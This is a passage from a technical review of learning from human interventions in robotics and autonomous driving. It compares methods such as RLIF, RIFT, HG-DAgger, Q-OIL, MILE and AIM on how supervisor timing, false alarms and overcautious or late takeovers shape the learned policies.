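| No false alarms or misses | 66% ± 18 | 99% ± 0 |
| False alarm in 60% of runs | 56% ± 14 | 95% ± 2 |
| False alarm in 90% of runs | 67% ± 14 | 91% ± 3 |
| False alarm in 98% of runs | 43% ± 19 | 78% ± 7 |
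| False alarm in 99% of runs | 59% ± 24 | 61% ± 17 |
| Misses 60% of the steps that call for a stop | 56% ± 22 | 99% ± 1 |
| Misses 90% of them | 45% ± 24 | 99% ± 1 |
| Misses 99% of them | 20% ± 19 | 95% ± 2 |

RLIF's intervals are so wide that most of the differences within its column are uninformative. The clear exception is its collapse when interventions came 32 steps late. RIFT still performed well except when nearly every run had a false alarm. Each alarm ended the run, so the policy had fewer landings to learn from. With false alarms in 99% of runs, the two methods were indistinguishable.

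False alarms had no clear effect on RLIF, which succeeded about as often with no false alarms as with one in 90% of runs. This result may not apply to overcautious supervisors, because the false alarms came at random, whatever the lander was doing, while a cautious driver's would come mainly when the car passes something. Random alarms don't encourage timid flying, because a lander that hovers is exposed to them for longer than one that lands promptly.

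The results for missed interventions are also more reassuring than they should be, because the simulated supervisor made a new random choice at each step. A supervisor looking at a phone would miss 100 steps in a row. But a simulated supervisor that missed 99% of the steps that called for a stop would still have a 63% chance of stopping a lander that kept breaking the rule for 100 steps.

### A supervisor who objects to good landings

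Another lander experiment comes closer to testing a cautious supervisor. Pronovost and colleagues tightened the limit on descent speed until it ruled out some, and then all, of the speeds at which an expert policy normally descends, so the supervisor now objected to sound flying in one part of the task.

RLIF again avoided the ground. RIFT still learned to land, but it approached the pad more slowly than either the expert or the prior policy. When its first attempt failed, it sometimes circled back for a second, which neither of them had done. The strict supervisor therefore produced a more cautious policy that still completed the task, like the car that passes the van slowly.

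RIFT could produce unsafe policies when a danger didn't trigger an intervention. Some of its landers crashed into the ground when the emergency stop depended only on the craft's horizontal movement, because that rule didn't cover crashing. A supervisor who worries a lot about one danger and ignores another could therefore produce a policy that is overcautious about the first but still reckless about the other.

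None of these experiments used human subjects, so they show what each method learns from a given pattern of interventions, but not which patterns people produce.

### Small penalties and large rewards

The third premise is clearly false if the policy earns a large reward for finishing its task. Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026) tested this combination in *Res-HIL* on a real robot arm that inserted pegs, routed cables and fitted a lid. They froze a policy trained on 20 demonstrations and trained a second network to adjust its actions. The reward was 10 for a success and −2 for a failure.

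Each intervention reduced the reward for the three actions before it, by 0.05 for the latest, 0.03 for the one before and 0.018 for the earliest, or about 0.1 in total. Only the first two interventions in an attempt counted, so the total penalty could not exceed about 0.2. A success five seconds away was worth 3.4 after discounting, so a policy that froze to avoid interventions would have given up far more reward than the penalties it avoided.

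The trained policies were faster and more reliable than the frozen policy on all five tasks. The average time for a successful attempt fell from 7.7 to 5.5 seconds, and success on the easiest task rose from 36% to 100%. The small penalty also helped the robot learn. Training on that task took 8 minutes with the penalty, while a policy trained without it had reached only 92% success after 30 minutes and still needed frequent help.

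These operators intervened only when the robot seemed likely to fail, cause damage or stray too far to recover, so they were not especially cautious. The comparison with and without the penalty covers success and training time but not speed, so the penalty may still have slowed the arm somewhat. HIL-SERL, an earlier method without this penalty, was faster on all three insertion tasks, but it also differed in other ways. In one task, it sometimes pushed the lid straight through the opening, which the researchers counted as a failure.

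A penalty can also be much larger than engineers intend. Many learning algorithms assign zero value to anything after an episode ends. Suppose the rest of a trip carries a reward of 5, and the car can reach it either by passing the van or by taking a detour that never draws an intervention. If each intervention ends the episode, a 30% chance of one lowers the expected reward for passing the van by 1.5, on top of the 0.3 from the penalty itself.

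Pronovost and colleagues observed this effect directly. They set the penalty for interventions to zero but let each one end the episode permanently. The policy still learned to avoid interventions, and its success rate fell sharply. They fix this by stopping the recording at the intervention but still counting the estimated value of the state the policy had reached. If a policy becomes overly cautious, engineers should check how their software handles interrupted runs before they blame the supervisor.

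Teams can also ask supervisors to hold back from intervening. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that the timing of interventions significantly affected how well robots learned. Under its protocol, the operator lets a robot explore after a severe deviation, within safety limits, until the attempt times out. After five failed attempts in a row, the operator demonstrates the whole task. According to the paper, people can't follow these rules strictly. The rules are also unsuitable for a car near pedestrians.

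### A risk threshold based on the policy's doubt

Cautious supervisors can influence HG-DAgger in one way that doesn't depend on their corrections. Kelly and colleagues built their driving policy from several neural networks that each proposed a steering angle and a speed. The more the networks disagree, the more doubt the policy has. If v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the proposed steering angles and speeds, then

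doubt = √(v₁² + v₂²).

The computer logs the policy's doubt each time the human takes over. The risk threshold τ is the average of the most recent quarter of these entries, because the latest interventions involve policies that most resemble the finished one. The method classifies a situation as safe if the policy's doubt is at most τ.

Suppose that doubt is 0.01 when the car should start to turn around the van and grows by 0.002 with every step that it fails to do so. Operator A always takes over at step 10, when doubt is 0.03, and operator B at step 25, when it is 0.06:

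| Who made the last quarter of the interventions | τ | Steps classified as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.030 | From step 11 |
| A 60%, B 40% | 0.042 | From step 17 |
| B | 0.060 | From step 26 |

Supervisors who take over early lower the threshold τ, so more situations count as unsafe, while those who take over late raise it. Only the last quarter of the log affects τ, so supervisor B could set it alone by working the final shifts. All this assumes that doubt rises with danger. If all the networks agree on driving straight at the van, doubt stays low, and the timing of the takeover hardly affects τ.

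The threshold worked well in the original study. In simulation, cars that started in situations classified as safe had a collision rate 12 times lower than those that started in situations classified as unsafe, and left the road 20 times less often per metre. Across 40 obstacle layouts, the learned threshold was close to the best possible threshold for telling free road from obstacles and the roadside. Raising it even modestly made dangerous areas count as safe, and lowering it made it too conservative. The study did not compare early and late supervisors.

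Kelly and colleagues used the threshold only to assess the finished policy, so it didn't make the car drive more cautiously. But they suggest that a future system could hand control to a safer, more conservative controller when doubt exceeds the threshold. A supervisor who intervenes early would then make the car switch to that controller more often, even if the policy had learned only good corrections.

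### Training a program to block dangerous actions

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), an early attempt to replace the human supervisor, had to deal with overcaution directly. For about four and a half hours, a person watched a program learn to play Atari games and blocked any action that would cause what the researchers had defined as a catastrophe, such as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. The program received a penalty for each blocked action. A second program, the Blocker, then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over the supervision.

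The Blocker scores each action and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. The researchers wanted to miss as few catastrophes as possible, even if that meant more false alarms. They describe starting with a very low threshold, which blocks many harmless actions, and raising it until the player can learn the game. An overcautious Blocker can make the game unlearnable, but engineers can correct it by raising the threshold, which they can't do with an overcautious human supervisor.

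In Pong and Space Invaders, the Blocker prevented every catastrophe and the players still learned to score well. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, an early Blocker failed after the player found an unfamiliar way to die that earned more points. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in its 20,000 training labels and retrained it. The death rate then fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Without supervision, the rate was 0.005.

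Saunders and colleagues also tested whether penalties alone would keep the players safe. After the human's shift, they stopped blocking actions but kept a penalty for each catastrophe. In Pong and Road Runner, the catastrophes never stopped, even though the penalty was larger than anything the player could gain. Further tests in Pong suggested that forgetting was the cause. Once the player had avoided the forbidden zone for a while, it had few recent examples of the penalty, and the probability of the bad action sometimes rose back to as much as 0.3.

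The human has much more work to do when the player rarely attempts a catastrophe. In Pong, the Blocker needed about 120 examples of catastrophes. The player attempted one every 166 observations, and the human took 0.8 seconds per observation, so collecting the examples took a little over four hours. A player that had already learned to avoid the zone would attempt a catastrophe about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting the same number of examples would take about 110 days.

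*UniIntervene++* (2026) automates more of the supervisor's job by training an intervention agent alongside the policy. The agent decides when to intervene, what correction to make and when to return control, while a human remains ready to take over if it fails.

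## Methods that correct or replace the human's timing

Engineers can respond to badly timed interventions by correcting the logs afterwards, modelling how people decide to intervene, or having the machine decide when to ask for help. *Physical AI* treats who takes control, when the machine asks for help, and how much weight each recorded step gets as separate choices, so a team can combine these approaches.

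### Moving real corrections earlier

Supervisors can label their own delays in hindsight, but a carmaker can't easily ask the drivers of a whole fleet to do so. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the logs to estimate what the car should have done before each takeover.

The researchers' driving policy proposes 32 paths for the next six seconds, follows the one with the highest confidence score, and plans again a tenth of a second later. Whenever a driver takes over, the car saves the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after. About 36% of the raw takeovers involved navigation (such as a missed right turn), 34% lane changes and 22% obstacle avoidance. After removing faulty recordings, the researchers had 11,162 takeovers left.

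In direct imitation, the training target at each moment is the path the car took over the next six seconds. If the driver intervened three seconds into that path, the target contains three seconds of the policy's mistake followed by three seconds of correction. A policy that copies it learns to make the mistake and then react late.

Ren and colleagues create alternatives by moving the correction earlier. If p(s) is the car's recorded position s seconds from now, then shifting the path by Δ seconds gives

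new position after s seconds = p(s + Δ) − p(Δ).

The method skips the first Δ seconds of the recording and starts the rest from the car's current position, with Δ set to 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds. The researchers reject a shifted path if its starting speed differs from the car's by more than 5 m/s, or its heading by more than 30 degrees.

A shifted path can still be dangerous. Suppose the driver swerves around the parked van at step 25 and steers back into the lane at step 60. Shifting the path 1 second earlier moves the swerve to step 15 and the return to step 50, which is safe because the car reaches the van at step 40 and is soon past it. Shifting it 2.5 seconds earlier moves the swerve to step 0, when the car should have started to turn, but also moves the return to step 35, so the car hits the van. In two of the four real examples that Ren and colleagues illustrate, some shifted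 paths leave the drivable area.

They therefore add the policy's 32 paths and three random variations of each, and train a second network to score all the candidates. In ordinary driving, and in human driving after a takeover, the network learns to give the highest score to the candidate closest to the recorded path. In the six seconds before a takeover, this objective has a tenth of its usual weight, and an extra penalty pushes the recorded path's score below a kind of average of the alternatives' scores. The penalty doesn't mark any alternative as correct, because the car never drove them.

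The best candidate replaces the recorded path only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if it scores more than 0.1 higher. All other targets stay the same. The researchers then retrain the part of the policy that plans and selects paths.

This can also undo an unnecessary intervention. DRARL would discard a casual takeover, but here the policy's original plan is one of the candidates and can score higher than the recorded braking. But the scoring network has to learn to recognize good driving from other data, because its training treats every takeover as evidence against the recorded path, even an unnecessary one.

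The researchers tested the policies on 587 reconstructed scenes from other takeovers. The simulator generates the camera images and laser scans that the car would record as it moves. The table gives success rates, with the number of scenes worked out from the percentages:

| Situation | Scenes | Before training | Direct imitation | Repaired targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 245 | 86.94% | 84.90% | 92.65% |
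| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 61.40% | 78.95% | 82.46% |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 49 | 40.82% | 38.78% | 51.02% |
| Junction | 189 | 67.72% | 74.07% | 77.25% |
| Unprotected left turn | 47 | 42.55% | 63.83% | 72.34% |
| All | 587 | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

Repairing the targets led to 37 more successes than direct imitation. Direct imitation did worse than the original policy by about five scenes when another car cut in and by one scene when passing an obstacle. One might expect this if direct imitation copies late reactions, but differences this small are weak evidence of harm.

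Replacing more targets did not help. The method replaced 34% of the targets in the six seconds before takeovers and succeeded in 81.39% of 591 scenes. A version without the score margin and the six-second limit replaced 78% and succeeded in 79.36%, a difference of about 12 scenes. A version without the penalty on recorded paths replaced 40% and succeeded in 77.16%, so choosing the right targets seems to matter more than the number replaced.

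The result also depends heavily on which time shifts are included. With shifts of up to 1.5 seconds, the success rate was 75.93%, hardly better than direct imitation. Adding shifts of 2 and 2.5 seconds raised it to 81.48%. This improvement is plausible because drivers often take more than 2 seconds to respond. But Ren and colleagues report only one success rate per setting, without the spread across repeated training runs, so some of the improvement may be due to chance.

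A policy that had become overcautious on ordinary roads could pass all of the paper's tests. Every test scene comes from a takeover, and the simulator's other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. The checks named in the paper cover collisions and invalid outputs.

### Preferring the expert's action

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TakeAD*, use takeovers as comparisons. At each step of a takeover, training treats the expert's action as better than the action the policy would most likely have chosen. If π gives the policy's probability for each action, the penalty is

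−ln σ(β ln[π(expert's action) / π(policy's action)] − γ) + ln σ(−γ),

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β and γ are both 0.1. If the policy gives the expert's swerve a probability of 10% and driving straight 60%, the penalty is about 0.10. It falls to zero once the swerve is the most probable action.

The policy first imitates the expert's actions and then trains on these comparisons. In tests on 220 simulated routes, one round of imitation alone raised the success rate from 25.4% to 29.8%, comparisons alone raised it to 33.2%, and both together raised it to 34.9%. Liu, Gao and colleagues explain that imitation makes good actions more likely without making bad ones less likely. Repeating the whole cycle, with new takeovers each time, raised the success rate to 40.8%.

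The expert here was a program with perfect information about the simulated traffic. It took over for two seconds as soon as it detected a collision risk or its steering differed too much from the policy's, so it had none of a human driver's delay. With a real driver who takes over at step 25, the comparison would correctly favour the swerve at that step, but the policy would learn nothing from it about step 0. Ren and colleagues also tried a scoring network inspired by TakeAD that always preferred the recorded takeover path to the alternatives. With it, the success rate was 76.31%, compared with 81.39% for their own method.

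Simulated experts can also take over too early. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) examined a related method from *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) by running several takeover triggers on identical drives and comparing when each fired with when the car crashed. The results suggest that triggers based on disagreement with an expert can fire when no intervention is needed yet, because there is often more than one good way to drive. *Learning from Mistakes* adds training data from the second before each takeover. It has no expert driving for that second, so it trains the model on a written description of the situation instead.

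### Inferring the policy from interventions and silence

A model of how people decide to intervene can extract information from the steps at which they do nothing. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, assume that a supervisor compares what they would do with what they expect the robot to do, and intervenes if the difference is worth the effort. In their model,

P(intervene in s) = average over a of Φ(average over a′ of [ln π_h(a|s) − ln π_h(a′|s)] − c).

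Here a is an action the human might take, drawn from the human's policy π_h, and a′ is an action the human expects from the robot. The effort of intervening is c, and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The model uses the logarithms as a measure of how good the actions are, because it assumes that people are more likely to choose better actions.

Suppose a supervisor approaching the van would turn 95% of the time and drive straight 5% of the time:

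| Supervisor expects the car to drive straight | Effort c | Chance of intervening |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 1 | 87% |
| 10% of the time | 1 | 23% |
| 80% of the time | 3 | 25% |

MILE trains two networks together, a policy that takes the place of π_h and a model of what the supervisor expects. It adjusts both until the formula predicts the recorded interventions, and the policy also learns to copy the human's corrections. In the table's first row, the formula makes silence unlikely, so if the supervisor does stay silent, training can make driving straight more probable under π_h or change the modeled expectations. Only the policy runs on the finished robot.

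In the last two rows, a supervisor who trusts the car and one who finds intervening tiresome behave almost identically. Korkmaz and Bıyık set c by hand for each task, so a wrong value can distort what the policy learns. The formula also cannot represent a supervisor who was looking at a phone, and it treats that supervisor's silence as a judgement about the robot.

In four simulated tasks, MILE matched or beat HG-DAgger, RLIF, Sirius and Intervention Weighted Regression with the same number of interventions. But the simulated supervisor used MILE's own formula to decide when to intervene, which gave MILE an advantage. The test on a real robot arm, with a human supervisor, is better evidence. MILE learned to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole, reaching 80% success after four rounds of three runs each, while the imitation methods made little progress.

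Korkmaz and Bıyık also checked whether the formula describes how real people intervene. Ten participants watched three runs to learn what the robot could do, then supervised it and intervened 30 to 40% of the time. MILE predicted the interventions better than always guessing "no intervention", and better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds. But the participants had a fresh and fairly accurate idea of the robot's abilities, which a supervisor may lack after the policy has changed several times.

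The formula also depends only on the current situation, though Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may wait to see whether a robot recovers. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' data, stalled progress predicted takeovers better than the quality of the latest action did, so a model like MILE may need some memory of the preceding seconds.

### Rewarding corrections without trusting them

Q-OIL does not use the takeover as a label for the steps before it, so it does not have to interpret the timing. Teegavarapu and colleagues also had reason to distrust the corrections themselves. After the average correcting action, the robot was about three times as many steps from its goal as it would have been after the best available action. For an ordinary demonstration, it was about twice as many. In 30% of the correction segments, the robot ended further from success than it began.

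The bonus that Q-OIL gives each human step therefore only makes similar actions attractive to explore, and the task reward determines whether they work. Its two networks learn from these targets:

task value = r + γ × (task value of the next step)

optimistic value = r + b + γ × (task value of the next step)

The task reward is r, the discount factor is γ, and the bonus b applies only to steps under human control. The policy learns to maximise the optimistic value and, to a lesser extent, to copy the corrections.

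Both targets use the task value for later steps, which keeps the bonus from spreading back to the robot's mistakes. Teegavarapu and colleagues show why this is needed with a robot crossing a 20-by-20 grid. When they used a single estimate, the bonus spread to every square the robot had visited, and the robot got stuck. With two estimates, the values rose steadily towards the goal.

A late takeover gives Q-OIL less useful guidance but doesn't teach it that the preceding mistake was correct. The robot can still learn to turn earlier by itself if the task reward favours it. After an unnecessary takeover, the robot tends to imitate a correction it didn't need, at least for a while.

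Q-OIL learned best of the six methods that the researchers tested with human supervisors in simulation. The researchers also used it to improve large pretrained models on two-armed robots. Q-OIL succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts to put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket, while a version without the bonus never succeeded. It also succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts to pour coffee beans from a test tube, compared with 3 of 10 without the bonus. The share of steps under human control fell from 25% to 18% on the backpack task and from 24% to 11% on the coffee task.

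Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest experts, and imitation methods such as HG-DAgger were competitive when the simulated experts were perfect. Q-OIL also needs a task reward and a setting where failures during training do little harm, such as a table where a person can put a dropped bottle back. Engineers can't let a car learn from collisions on a public road.

### Learning when to ask

If the machine requests help at the right time, the person doesn't have to watch for errors. The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM), by Cai and colleagues, learns when to request help from two complete runs in which a person supervises and decides when to take over. After those runs, the policy starts making its own requests.

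AIM trains a network to score each action by how likely a human is to object to it. In states where the human was in control, the human's action gets a target of −1, and the policy's action gets +1 if it differs from the human's by more than a set amount. Training also passes scores back to earlier steps, multiplying them by 0.99 for each step. AIM requests help when the policy's action scores above a threshold, which is set so that about 5% of the policy's recorded steps would exceed it. The human then keeps control until the policy would act similarly.

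Many earlier methods request human help when several copies of the policy disagree. Cai and colleagues show a case in which the car ahead suddenly turns right and the copies agree on a dangerous action, so the method makes no request. The copies can also keep disagreeing after the policy has learned to drive well, causing needless requests.

The researchers compared methods on a driving simulator with a budget of 2,000 steps of the expert's attention:

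| Method | Who starts a takeover | Expert actions | Total steps of driving | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Expert | 900 | 2,000 | 61% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | Robot, when copies of the policy disagree | 2,000 | 3,600 | 60% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot, when the state is unfamiliar or success looks unlikely | 2,000 | 9,500 | 58% |
| AIM | Robot, using the learned score | 1,900 | 7,700 | 82% |

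The expert succeeded 84% of the time. AIM's lead over the other robot-gated methods shows that its requests were better chosen. The comparison with HG-DAgger depends on how one counts effort, because a human-gated expert has to watch every step. AIM received about twice as many expert actions for the same budget, which is a fair comparison if an hour of watching takes as much effort as an hour of driving.

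The experts in these experiments were neural networks, even in the runs labeled human-gated. They took over whenever the policy's action differed enough from theirs, which is also the rule AIM assumes. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a correct expert and did not test the method with people.

### Judging requests instead of copying takeovers

Xue, An and Yan (2025) designed the method in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* for supervisors who react late or drive badly. A separate program, the gating agent, decides when to request help. The person then drives for four steps and says whether the request was justified and whether this stretch of driving was better than the previous one.

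The gating agent learns to make requests that people approve of and that lead to driving they prefer. Its reward at each step is

request judgement + 0.03 × (estimated quality of the driving that follows).

A network learns to estimate this quality from the human's comparisons. The driving policy gets a reward of −1 for the step just before a request and 0 for its other steps, and it never copies the human. RLIF uses the same rewards, but with human takeovers in place of requests.

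Judging a request is easier than watching for danger, because the person has time to look at the situation and doesn't have to react to a surprise. Xue and colleagues tested the method with students who were new to the driving simulator, and added random control delays and changes of speed to make their interactions worse. Each method had 20,000 steps of training:

| Method | Steps requiring a person | Safety cost during training | Success in testing |
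|---|---|---|---|
| RLIF | 20,000 | 63 | 19% |
| Program that copies human takeover decisions | 9,400 | 66 | 0% |
| Xue and colleagues | 7,900 | 51 | 40% |

Participants rated the concentration required at 1.6 out of 5, compared with 4.7 for RLIF, and their stress at 2.0, compared with 4.3. The new policy had a higher safety cost per test drive than RLIF's (5.8 against 3.9), but it also earned about 55% more reward per drive, so it probably drove further.

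The paper also proves a limit on how much worse the combined driving of human and policy can be than the better of the two alone. The limit is 2ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest error in the estimated quality of a step and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 200. If the reward for each step is between 0 and 1, no policy can earn a total discounted reward above 100, so the guarantee is useful only if the estimates are extremely accurate.

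### Which human faults a request rule inherits

A program that copies people's takeover decisions can copy their faults. In one simulated drive, Xue and colleagues found that such a program was likely to request help at a safe moment near a hazard, which they attribute to overcautious human supervisors. In separate tests with simulated supervisors, they trained the policy the same way and changed only the rule for requesting help. On a walking task, the score fell from 118 with their rule to 6 with a rule that copied takeovers. The copied rule did little harm on a hopping task, where the score fell from 94 to 90.

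AIM depends less on when the human took over, because its labels compare the human's action with the policy's and don't directly record the takeover time. But the labels come only from states in which the human was in control, so if drivers always take over at step 25, AIM has no direct labels for steps 0 to 24. Passing scores backwards can help. With nothing else affecting them, a score of 1 at step 25 would become 0.78 at step 0. But it would also become 0.74 at step −5, when nothing is wrong yet, so the scores don't show where the error began. Overcautious corrections are a more direct problem, because if the human brakes for no reason and the policy would have kept driving, AIM learns to ask for help there.

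Judging requests afterwards reduces the influence of slow reactions and fatigue, but it doesn't make people agree on how much risk is acceptable.

Some newer methods learn from the robot's progress or the results of helping it. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) requests help based on a general-purpose network's estimate of the robot's progress. Across eight simulated and real tasks, this consistently improved how often the robot succeeded alone, and it balanced speed and accuracy in detecting failures better than earlier methods. It doesn't depend on any supervisor's threshold, but progress may again be a poor guide to danger in driving.

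Jiang and colleagues train their exploring robot on data about how much past interventions helped, so that it asks for a person's help when that help is likely to improve the outcome. The robot made fewer unnecessary requests and supported novices better without making experts perform worse. However, if a novice's help rarely improves the outcome, a safety-critical robot trained this way may learn to stop asking even when it is in danger.

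### When nobody is watching

A human supervisor can notice a problem that the machine cannot detect. If the car's sensors miss the parked van, neither the policy nor a request rule that uses the same data can detect it. This concern is realistic, because Wang and Zhou saw vehicles on video that did not appear in the recorded signals.

In the method by Xue and colleagues, people judge only the requests that the gating agent makes, so they correct wrong requests but usually not missing ones. If the agent makes no request as the car heads for the van, the policy's steps enter the training data with a reward of 0, the same as good driving.

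Suppose the car needs help on 10 of 1,000 passes, and the rule misses 3 of them because they involve a type of van it can't detect. The policy learns from the other 7, requests become rarer, and the team may think the car is nearly finished. If people reviewed a random tenth of the recordings in which the car made no request, they would have only a 27% chance of seeing at least one of the three failures. For a 95% chance, they would have to review about 63% of those recordings, which would use up much of the time that robot gating was meant to save.

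Even a correct request can come too late for someone who wasn't watching. AIM's simulated expert took over instantly, but human drivers take about 2.7 seconds on average. If the request comes at step 0, an average driver takes control about 18 metres from the van, which is enough to stop on a dry road but not on a wet one. A driver who needs 10 seconds to look up and take control would need the request 10 seconds before the car should start to turn. TimelyDAgger's adaptive threshold could make future requests come earlier, but the machine would then have to predict its own errors from further away. Robot arms can often avoid this problem by stopping until someone arrives.
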